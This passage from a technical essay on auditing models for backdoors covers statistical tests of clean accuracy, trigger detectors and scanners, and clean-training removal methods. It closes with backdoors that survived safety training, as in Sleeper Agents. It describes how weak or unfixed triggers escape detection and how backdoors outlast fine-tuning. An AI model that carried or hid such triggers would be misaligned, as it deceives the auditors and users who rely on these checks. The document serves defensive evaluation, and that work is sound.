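Agreement counts only final answers. The KL divergence also detects changes in the probabilities behind them:

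KL(p ‖ p*) = average over inputs of Σ_i p_i (log p_i − log p*_i)

Here p_i is the clean model's probability for answer i, and p*_i is the suspect's. Suppose the clean model gives Nairobi 0.90, Mombasa 0.05 and all other answers combined 0.05, while the suspect gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Both models answer Nairobi, so accuracy and agreement don't change, but the KL divergence is 0.27. Swapping the models in the formula gives 0.44, so a report has to state the order.

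Zhang and colleagues also use the squared distance between probabilities, the squared distance between the raw scores behind them, and the correlation between the two models' accuracies on individual inputs. The distance between raw scores can be misleading, because adding the same number to all of one model's raw scores can increase the distance without changing any probability.

The paper's "Jensen-Shannon divergence" seems to differ from the standard quantity, which can't exceed 0.693 with natural logarithms. The paper's table includes values as high as 1.598. These are probably averages of the KL divergence in both directions, so they aren't comparable with standard Jensen-Shannon values.

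Networks with nearly the same accuracy can still differ considerably. In tests on small colour photographs, a clean network scored 94.72%, and two backdoored networks scored 94.79% and 94.74%. The KL divergence from the clean network was 0.051 for the first backdoored network and 0.193 for the second, and the correlations were 0.739 and 0.547.

The first backdoored network started from the clean network's weights and the second from random ones, which probably explains much of the difference. Reese and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch with different seeds had very different weights, while adding a backdoor to a pre-trained network changed its weights only slightly. To judge a suspect model's KL divergence, the evaluator needs to know the usual divergence between clean models trained from the same starting weights with different seeds.

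Two correct answers from language models rarely match word for word, so agreement should be measured by comparing final answers or the judge's verdicts. Computing KL divergence requires access to both models' next-token probabilities on the same text.

### Common faults

**Comparing only with the base model.** Das and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the original Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 0.46 on MMLU. Most of the backdoored models scored within 0.05 of it, and they concluded that the models largely kept their utility. This comparison doesn't separate the backdoor's effect from the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning causes. A drop of 0.05 also isn't small. Guessing on a four-option test scores 0.25, so a fall from 0.46 to 0.41 removes almost a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

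**Using one seed.** This is common. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

A test can miss a loss in accuracy if it is so easy that both models score close to 100%, or so hard that they do no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues' models scored near chance on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to and one of the five benchmarks in their average. If accuracy had fallen by 5 points on each of the other four benchmarks and had not changed on WinoGrande, the average would have fallen by only 4 points.

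A chat model is trained with particular markers around each message, and a fine-tuned model may also have been trained with a fixed opening instruction. If the suspect model is tested in its supplier's format and the clean model in a generic one, the difference in their scores reflects the format as well as the models. The evaluator should save the exact text sent to each model and repeat part of the test in a second format. If the gap in scores disappears or reverses, the first result depended on the format.

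## Deciding whether a difference is real and what it says about a trigger

Suppose a matched clean model gets 88.0% of 2,000 test items right and the suspect model gets 87.4%, a difference of 12 errors. The evaluator has to work out whether chance could produce that gap and whether the true loss could be larger than the measured 0.6 percentage points. Whatever the answers, the gap is usually very weak evidence about whether the model has a hidden trigger.

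### One gap, two error bars

The 2,000 items are a sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked, and another sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If the evaluator treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.880 × 0.120 + 0.874 × 0.126) / 2,000] = 1.04 points

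A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The difference is therefore −0.6 points, give or take 2.0, so the suspect model could be anywhere from 2.6 points worse than the clean model to 1.4 points better.

This wastes information, because both models answered the same items:

| | Suspect right | Suspect wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model right | 1,720 | 40 |
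| Clean model wrong | 28 | 212 |

On 1,932 items the models were both right or both wrong. The whole difference comes from the 40 items that the suspect lost and the 28 that it gained. A paired analysis works with the difference on each item, which is −1, 0 or +1, and its standard error is:

√{[(40 + 28)/2,000 − 0.006²] / 2,000} = 0.41 points

The difference is now −0.6 points, give or take 0.8. To get the same precision from separate samples, the evaluator would need about 12,700 items for each model.

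Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions. Pairing narrows the error bars if the models tend to find the same questions hard, which is very likely for two fine-tunes of one base model. It requires results for each question, so an evaluator who has only a supplier's overall score can't use it.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the 68 items on which the models differed:

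(40 − 28)² / (40 + 28) = 2.12

If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15). The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show retention

A result of p ≈ 0.15 does not show that the suspect has kept its clean accuracy, because a test with too few items can miss a real difference. With 50 items instead of 2,000, these two models would differ on only one or two, and almost any pair of similar models would show no significant difference.

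An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, whereas a non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the suspect model's loss in clean accuracy is unacceptable. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss is below that margin.

| Analysis | Lower end of the interval | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
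|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | −2.6 | Not met | Not met |
| Paired | −1.4 | Met | Not met |

So the paired data show that the suspect is less than 2 points worse than this clean model, but they don't show whether it is more or less than 1 point worse.

Testing more items could show whether the loss is within the 1-point margin. If the two models were equally accurate and differed on 3.4% of items, as they did here, about 2,700 items would give an 80% chance of showing that it is. If the true loss were 0.6 points, the same chance would require about 16,700 items, because the test would have to distinguish 0.6 from 1.0.

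The margin should depend on the model's intended use. One extra error in 100 answers may be fine for a geography quiz but not for a tool that checks drug doses. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, since anyone who has seen a difference of −1.4 can choose a margin of 1.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that sets such bounds in advance.

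Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, the number of items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the per-item difference) / δ²

By this formula, the 2,000-item test would usually detect a loss of 1.2 points or more, but reliably detecting a loss of 0.6 points would take about 7,400 items.

In his own example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation seems to contain an error, because his assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he used, so about 730 questions would be enough. The advice is still sensible, particularly for detecting losses smaller than 3 points.

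### When the error bars are too narrow

These calculations treat the 2,000 items as independent, but often they aren't. A test set may include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into many languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong, so the test provides less information than 2,000 independent items would.

The remedy is a clustered standard error, which counts related items as a group. For one reading test, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, the increase was only about 10%. If clustering doubled the paired standard error in the 2,000-item example, the lower end of the interval would move to −2.2, and the suspect would no longer meet the 2-point margin.

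A geography test could easily have this problem, because ten wordings of "What is the capital of Kenya?" are much closer to one question than to ten independent ones.

Language models add another source of variation because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, notes that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The software uses decades-old statistical methods to handle paired items, clusters and many benchmarks at once.

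The evaluator can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller calculates that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of its average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

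Always taking the model's most probable answer also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes what the test measures. In one example, a model that averages 67% on true-or-false questions scores 75% when it always gives its likelier answer. The test should use random sampling if users will run the suspect model that way.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the example's standard error of 0.41 points were 40% too small, the lower end of the interval would be about −1.9, and the suspect would barely meet the 2-point margin. If it were 60% too small, the lower end would be −2.6, and the suspect would miss the margin.

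The same paper uses a null test, which can catch this with little extra work. The evaluator samples the clean model twice and analyses the second set of answers as if they came from a suspect model. Across many such comparisons, about 5% should be significant. If far more are, the error bars are too narrow.

### Variation between training runs

The paired test compares two particular models, which is enough to decide whether the suspect model is fit for a task that the clean model already does well. The test can't show that the triggered examples caused a loss in accuracy, because two clean models trained with different random seeds would also differ.

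Suppose the evaluator trains five matched clean models, and they score 88.0%, 87.3%, 88.5%, 87.6% and 88.1% on the 2,000 items. Their average is 87.9% and their standard deviation is 0.46 points. A sixth clean model should then usually score within this range:

87.9 ± 2.78 × 0.46 × √(1 + 1/5) = 87.9 ± 1.4

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The suspect's 87.4% is well inside the range, so its score needs no explanation. A much larger test set wouldn't change this, because testing on more items doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

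With only the first two clean models, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the range would be about 8 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Three clean models are the bare minimum, and five are much better. The spread also has to be measured on the task in question, since Zhou and colleagues found it far wider on some tasks than on others.

A researcher who wants to know how much a kind of backdoor usually lowers clean accuracy has to train several backdoored models as well. An evaluator with only one suspect model can't do this, and can say only whether that model's accuracy would be unusual among clean models.

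### Many benchmarks at once

An evaluator who tests 20 separate abilities at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, if the suspect model is unchanged and the tests are independent.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Holm's version gives the same protection and misses fewer real losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The number of tests should include every class and topic the evaluator looked at, not only those reported.

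A non-inferiority test needs no correction for multiple benchmarks if the suspect model has to meet the margin on all 20, because one real loss is enough to make a pass unlikely. But an unchanged model may fail by chance. If it has an independent 90% chance of meeting each margin, it will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. The evaluator needs to use larger test sets, or choose a few main benchmarks in advance and use the rest to decide where to look further.

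### What zero false activations can show

Even if the hidden behaviour appears on none of 3,000 clean prompts, the false activation rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no activations is (1 − r)^3,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.1%. For any large number of prompts n with no activations, the limit is roughly 3/n.

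A false activation rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false activations a day for a service that answers 100,000 requests daily. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts. The finished agents that Hu and colleagues tested produced no malicious command on 300 ordinary requests. For a single agent, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 1%.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the evaluator must know what the hidden behaviour looks like to count it.

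### What a pass says about a hidden trigger

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change the probability that a model has a backdoor. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 10% of the models from some source have a backdoor, and that 95% of clean models and 93% of backdoored ones pass the clean-accuracy test. Then:

P(backdoor, given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.93) / (0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.8%

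Out of 1,000 such models, 948 would pass, and 93 of those would have a backdoor. Passing the test therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 9.8%.

The result depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.93/0.95, which is almost 1. Making the test more precise does little to change that ratio if the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy. Adding benchmarks also helps little. Ten independent tests with the same pass rates would lower the 10% probability only to 8.2%, and real benchmarks would lower it less because they overlap.

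Nobody knows the true pass rate for backdoored models in circulation. Attackers have good reason to keep it high, and most published experiments suggest that they can. If half of all backdoored models failed, a pass would lower the probability of a backdoor to 5.5%. The test is therefore more useful when attackers are careless, but an evaluator can't count on that.

### What a failure says

With the same invented figures, 52 of the 1,000 models would fail, and seven of those would have a backdoor. A failure therefore raises the probability that a model has a backdoor from 10% to 13.5%.

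The other 45 fail for ordinary reasons, such as harsher training settings, an unlucky seed, the wrong chat format or correct answers marked wrong. These causes are worth checking before looking for a trigger because they are more common and easier to rule out. A model that really performs worse may not be worth using, whatever the cause.

Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic about clean tests. They suggest that a defender could treat an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. Their ToxScreen models differed most from the matched clean models on that benchmark.

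I doubt this would work well in practice. The comparison requires a matched clean model, which they say a realistic defender wouldn't have. They also don't compare clean models with one another, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning without a backdoor would cause as large a shift. A large shift on TruthfulQA is a reason to investigate, but we would need to know the false alarm rate before treating it as evidence of a backdoor.

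### Detectors in the TrojAI programme

Tests designed to find backdoors can detect them much better than clean accuracy can, and their developers also run the tests on clean models to measure false alarms. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, did this on the largest scale.

In each round, the organisers trained many models with and without backdoors. They published some with labels so that research teams could build detectors, and kept others on servers at NIST to test the detectors the teams submitted. They used another hidden set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test. Some detectors examined the weights, and others searched for an input that would switch on a hidden behaviour.

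The main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The organisers had first scored the probabilities that detectors reported, but these were badly calibrated even when the detectors ranked models well, so a detector's "90%" can't be taken as a 90% chance of a backdoor.

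Among detectors that searched for triggers, the best published AUC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93 on image classifiers and between 0.92 and 0.95 on several earlier language tasks. Two teams reached 1.00 in a 2024 round on large language models. The best AUC on a network traffic classifier was 0.71.

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.92, set to flag 5% of clean models, would catch about 63% of backdoored ones. With a 10% prior, an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor to 58% and a pass would lower it to about 4%.

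These scores come from favourable conditions. The 2024 language-model round included only backdoored models that responded to each of their triggers more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four leading detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied a good deal, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question answering gave a different result. Most of the weaker backdoors in that round scored between 0.1 and 0.4, well below the 0.75 that official entries had to exceed, yet the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. So a weak trigger doesn't always escape detection. But an attacker who needs only occasional success could choose one, and a detector that scores perfectly on strong triggers may still miss it.

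Detectors also overfit the models they were trained on. One team's early entries in a 2021 image round did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. Several detectors that succeeded in one image round did badly on models from another. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A false alarm rate measured on one family of clean models may therefore be wrong for another.

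Some false alarms occur because a clean model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. An input that exploits the shortcut may work much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. In these cases, the detector has found a real weakness that nobody planted.

### Searching a model's memory for triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for language models that relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise their triggered examples. It needs neither the training data nor a clean comparison model.

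The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples its continuations under 510 different settings. These continuations often contain pieces of the model's training data. The scanner collects strings that recur in them and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is low, the model's next-word probabilities become more concentrated, and its answers change. It then tests whether any of the ten best candidates produces the hidden behaviour.

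The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and in 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

With zero false alarms out of 13, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for false activations. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to different questions unusually alike.

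The 41 models also aren't independent tests, because all of them had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same hidden behaviour. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and seed. The seed alone could determine whether the scanner caught a model. It caught two of three Llama models that were fine-tuned in the same way with small adapters.

For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate string at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. One of its five successes came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger, and they may be right, since they found that partial or altered triggers often work. But they report clean-model results only for the fixed-sentence test. Without such results for insecure code, it is hard to know how often some string would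 at least double the rate in a clean model.

An alarm from this scanner, unlike a low accuracy score, comes with a candidate trigger that the evaluator can try on fresh prompts and on other models. If the string makes the suspect model repeat a hostile sentence and has no such effect on clean models, the overall false alarm rate then hardly matters.

The scanner would probably work poorly on the geography model. It might well recover "Copper lantern", a fixed phrase that the model could have memorised. But the scanner's standard questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, don't include a wrong guess, so the model would have nothing to agree with. The evaluator would need prompts that contain guesses and a score for agreement, so they would already have to suspect that kind of behaviour.

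Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The sampling method was simpler than the full scanner's, but the result suggests that a model may not repeat a trigger that has no fixed wording.

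### Trying thousands of strings

Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct approach on their ToxScreen models. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared.

The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. However, the ranking test was much easier, because the researchers included the real trigger in the list and inserted it in the position used in training. An auditor would have to guess both the trigger and its position, so the results show only that a trigger can stand out once someone tries it.

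They also show how many false triggers a search can find. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that had learned to classify messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. For another backdoor in the same base model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

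Testing thousands of tokens raises the same problem as testing on many benchmarks, but on a much larger scale. If every one of 24,000 tokens had a true success rate of 53%, the highest-scoring token could still reach close to 70% on 150 prompts by chance. A candidate trigger therefore has to score well above the other strings, and the evaluator should test it again on new prompts.

The matched clean models provide a further check. For several of the safety classifiers, the real trigger succeeded on 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts in the backdoored model, while the clean version had no comparable outlier. A string that works equally well on both models probably exploits a general weakness in the base model's safety training.

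### How far each result moves the odds

Every row of the table starts from a 10% chance of a backdoor. The clean-accuracy figures are the invented ones, and the AUC row assumes normally distributed scores. The last row uses the scanner's results on the fixed hostile sentence, with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 21%.

| Test | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Chance of a backdoor after a pass | Chance after an alarm |
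|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 7% | 5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Detector with an AUC of 0.92 | 63% | 5% | 4.1% | 58% |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | 88% | 0–21% | 1.3–1.7% | 32–100% |

The range in the last cell is wide only because the test used just 13 clean models. If the scanner flagged none of 300 clean models, the false alarm rate would be at most about 1%, and an alarm would mean at least a 90% chance of a backdoor. Running a detector on more clean models may do more to make its alarms informative than improving the detector would.

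The low probability of a backdoor after a model passes the scan holds only for backdoors like the ones in the scanner's tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors. This scanner also misses many ordinary ones, including those triggered by a topic or a style. If half of the backdoors an evaluator worries about were of kinds that the scanner always misses, it would catch 44% of them overall, and a pass would lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to only about 6%.

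## Retesting after clean training meant to remove a backdoor

Further training on clean data might make a network forget a backdoor, as it can forget anything else it learned. A user might remove a backdoor this way by accident, when fine-tuning a downloaded model for a new task, or on purpose, when they suspect the model has one. In published tests, the backdoor sometimes survives and sometimes doesn't, depending on how much the training changes the weights and how much clean accuracy the tester is willing to lose.

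### Why clean data may leave the trigger working

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' explanation of forgetting gives some reason to hope that clean training will remove a backdoor. Clean training changes weights that the backdoor may need, and the new data has no examples containing the trigger, so nothing in the training restores those weights.

Clean training can fail to remove a backdoor because clean examples give almost no gradient to weights that matter only when the trigger is present. In the model that outputs w for clean inputs and w + v for triggered ones, mixed training left w = 1 and v = −2. Since v has no effect on the output for clean examples, its gradient on them is zero, and clean training leaves it at −2 however long it runs.

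Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks v, but very slowly. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) fine-tuned a backdoored image network for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0005, a decay of 0.001 and momentum. Those settings would move v only from −2 to about −1.95. The triggered output stays negative until v rises above −1, which would take about 140,000 steps.

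A backdoor that shares its weights with the clean task can survive clean training just as well. In the example with two sensors, clean readings are always equal, so clean training changes both weights by the same amount. The backdoor depends on the difference between the weights, which clean training doesn't change.

Real networks don't separate clean and triggered inputs perfectly, so clean training does disturb the backdoor, though perhaps not much. A well-trained network already gets most clean examples right, so its loss on them is small and its weights hardly change, as Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia*.

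Wei, Liu and Zha, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025), used clean data to fine-tune image networks with four different backdoors. They then tested networks with weights along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and up to the same distance beyond. For three of the four backdoors, clean loss fell steadily between the old and new weights while the trigger kept working. Beyond the new weights, attack success dropped considerably and clean loss hardly changed.

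They explain this with the same kind of approximation that EWC uses. If the backdoored network is at a minimum of the loss on triggered examples, then:

rise in triggered loss ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd

Here d is the change in the weights from fine-tuning, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the triggered loss, and t is the distance along the line, with t = 1 at the fine-tuned weights. Doubling t quadruples the increase in triggered loss. But if triggered outputs don't respond to changes in the direction of d, then dᵀHd is zero and increasing t doesn't raise the triggered loss.

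### Two tests at once

A removal method has to lower attack success while keeping clean accuracy. Achieving only one of these is easy, since an untouched network keeps its clean accuracy and scrambling the weights stops the backdoor.

After clean training, the attack success rate should fall to the rate at which a matched clean model gives the attacker's answer on the same triggered inputs. That rate may not be zero. For example, a clean classifier with ten equally common classes gives any one label to about 10% of images, if the test includes images that belong to that class. To judge clean accuracy, the evaluator needs to compare the model with a matched clean model that has had the same clean training, using a margin of acceptable difference chosen in advance.

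Papers often combine the two results into one score. Zhu and colleagues use a measure they call Fidelity:

Fidelity = (clean accuracy after − attack success after) / clean accuracy before

Suppose a network starts with 92% clean accuracy. If treatment leaves clean accuracy at 92% and attack success at 5%, Fidelity is 94.6%. Fidelity is the same if clean accuracy falls to 87% and attack success to zero, although few users would consider the two networks equally good.

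Wei and colleagues use a "defense effectiveness rating" from earlier work:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The formula treats a rise in attack success or clean accuracy as no change. A treatment that changes neither scores 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for partial success. Reporting the two separately is safer.

Even a low attack success rate may be too high. If the trigger works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who can try it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

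### Fine-tuning and forced forgetting in 2022

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested clean training in three situations. In the first, a user takes a backdoored image encoder, which turns images into features for other classifiers, and fine-tunes all of it for a new task. One pass through the new data cut attack success from 99.8% to 12.7%.

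In the second setting, the user adapts a backdoored classifier to a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning cut attack success from 94.5% to 22.1% in one case, but took 100 passes. In the third setting, the user keeps the original task and fine-tunes only to remove the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't always remove it, even on a clean copy of the network's own training data.

Their remedy was to raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly. High rates made the network forget the trigger, and low rates preserved its clean accuracy. In the second situation, this cut attack success to 9.6% in three passes, with clean accuracy at 93.6%. In the third, it cut the success of a trigger blended across the whole image from 99.7% to 8.2%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. The images had ten classes, so these rates could mean complete removal if the test included images from the target class, but otherwise some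 of the backdoor probably remained.

A network may retain traces of a backdoor that no longer works. After treatment cut attack success in one network from 95.4% to 7.3%, Sha and colleagues trained it again on data containing the same trigger. Attack success returned to 93.5% within two passes through the data, whereas a clean network needed seven to reach a similar level. The language models that Zheng and colleagues studied likewise retained facts they no longer produced. A retest that finds no working backdoor therefore applies only to the model as tested, and the evaluator has to repeat it after any later training on data from untrusted sources.

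SEAM, a more drastic approach by Zhu and colleagues, first trains the network on a few clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels until it forgets both the ordinary task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on correctly labelled images, which restore the ordinary task but contain nothing that would restore the backdoor.

Training on wrong labels avoids the small loss that correct labels produce. On 1,000 clean images, the predictions of a network with 92% accuracy differ from about 80 of the correct labels. If every image is given a wrong label, the predictions differ from at least 920 of them. Zhu and colleagues prove, for a linear approximation of the network, that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible with a given set of images.

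They checked the forgetting step on a network with 92% clean accuracy and 99% attack success. In each run, they trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images, mislabelling 100 in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero, with attack success falling slightly faster. The network would then pass a test of attack success but be useless, so the second step and the second test are necessary.

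With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, the full method reached about 90% Fidelity in under a minute. Three older methods took about an hour to reach between 50% and a little over 70%. Retraining stops once accuracy reaches 97% of its original value, but the method measures this on the same images it uses for retraining. Accuracy on new images could be lower, so the clean retest needs images not used in retraining.

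### Pushing the weights further away

Wei and colleagues turned their finding about distance into a removal method. It fine-tunes the network on clean data while pushing the weights of its linear layers as far as possible from their old values. The method minimises:

−distance from the old weights + λ × max(0, clean loss − 0.1)

The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that applies only when the average clean loss exceeds 0.1. The method also holds the overall size of the linear weights fixed. Otherwise, training could increase the distance by multiplying them all by the same number, often without changing any of the network's answers.

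In the main test, Wei and colleagues applied the method to seven backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. All figures are percentages:

| | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch: clean accuracy | 91.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| Small patch: attack success | 95.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Blended pattern: clean accuracy | 93.5 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
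| Blended pattern: attack success | 99.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of seven: clean accuracy | 91.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Average of seven: attack success | 96.9 | 38.9 | 0.5 |

The average for ordinary fine-tuning combines very different results. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated three of the seven backdoors and left a fourth working on 17% of triggered images, but the other three still worked on 75% to 96%. A tester who tried only the small patch would have concluded that ordinary fine-tuning was enough.

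Average clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point after ordinary fine-tuning, although three backdoors remained largely intact. Most of the increase came from one network whose clean accuracy started at only 84.5%. Better clean accuracy after treatment is therefore not evidence that the treatment removed a backdoor.

### How the permitted loss changes the verdict

A higher λ makes the distance method protect clean accuracy more strongly. For the blended pattern, Wei and colleagues report these results:

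| λ | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.22% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.17% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 4.28% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 23.36% |

Suppose an evaluator accepts a treatment only if attack success is below 5%. If clean accuracy may fall by up to 1 point, the settings of 20 and 30 both pass. If it may fall by only 0.7 points, the method fails, because only the setting of 40 stays within that limit and its attack success is far too high. But the losses of 0.77 and 0.69 points differ by only eight images in a test set of 10,000, so a verdict that depends on that difference needs a confidence interval.

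Schneider and colleagues studied a backdoor that can make a network classify an image as any of 1,000 classes. They stopped any treatment that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%, and they allowed clean data equal to 1% of the training set, or about 12,800 images. Under those limits, fine-tuning lowered attack success only from 80.1% to 70.3% in the most weakly poisoned network, and from 95.7% to 95.5% in the most heavily poisoned one. None of the three other methods they tried lowered attack success by more than 10 points.

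They also found that the backdoor weakens linearly as the defender gives up clean accuracy. Suppose attack success starts at 80% and falls by 5 points for every point of clean accuracy lost. If the defender accepts a loss of at most 2 points, attack success falls only to 70%, and the treatment looks like a failure. With a 10-point limit, it falls to 30%. This trade-off doesn't apply to every method, because some reconstruct the trigger and train against it, which lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

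Anyone who reports that a backdoor "survived" treatment should also report how much loss of clean accuracy was permitted, and whether that limit was relative or in percentage points. A clean network in this experiment scored 68.5%, so a loss of 2 points would leave 66.5%, while a relative loss of 2% would leave 67.1%.

The amount of clean data also matters. Within the same 2% limit, fine-tuning could completely remove the backdoor only with about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. Few people who download a model could check that many. The distance method needs much less data, but it too works less well with less data. Using 1% of the training data instead of 5% lowered clean accuracy for the small patch from 90.8% to 88.6% and raised attack success from 0.7% to 2.3%.

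### Retesting more than one ability

For language models, the test of clean accuracy has to cover abilities that the treatment didn't rehearse. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its method trains a backdoored model on new, harmless science questions and then makes it unlearn them, while rehearsing trivia questions throughout. This removes the backdoor along with what the model learned from the science questions.

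They tried two ways of unlearning. The first, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the science questions. The second rotates the model's internal representation of those questions until it points the opposite way. Each cell gives the result for the untreated model, then for gradient ascent, then for rotation:

| Model | Attack success (%) | Trivia accuracy (%) | Perplexity on short stories |
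|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.6 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 98.3 / 99.7 / 98.6 | 5.7 / 10.5 / 6.4 |
| Llama | 93.3 / 2.1 / 0.8 | 95.5 / 99.1 / 97.0 | 5.8 / 11.4 / 7.3 |
| Qwen | 98.5 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 91.3 / 93.3 / 90.2 | 5.5 / 9.2 / 6.1 |

Gradient ascent nearly doubled perplexity on stories for Mistral and Llama. Rotation raised perplexity much less, by 11% to 25%. This difference would not be visible from trivia scores alone, because models did better on trivia after gradient ascent than after rotation or no treatment.

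Rachapudi and colleagues suggest that trivia accuracy rose because the backdoor had sometimes activated on clean questions. Extra training on trivia seems at least as likely to explain the rise. Scores of 98% or 99% are also far above what models of this kind usually achieve on unseen trivia questions, so the test questions may have overlapped with the training data. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, which makes the results harder to compare with other work.

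### Backdoors that outlasted clean training

The best-known case of backdoors surviving later training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues' summary, *Sleeper Agents* fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which made it write insecure code. Both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. In Khilar's much smaller capital-city models, attack success was still 0.99 after one pass of clean fine-tuning.

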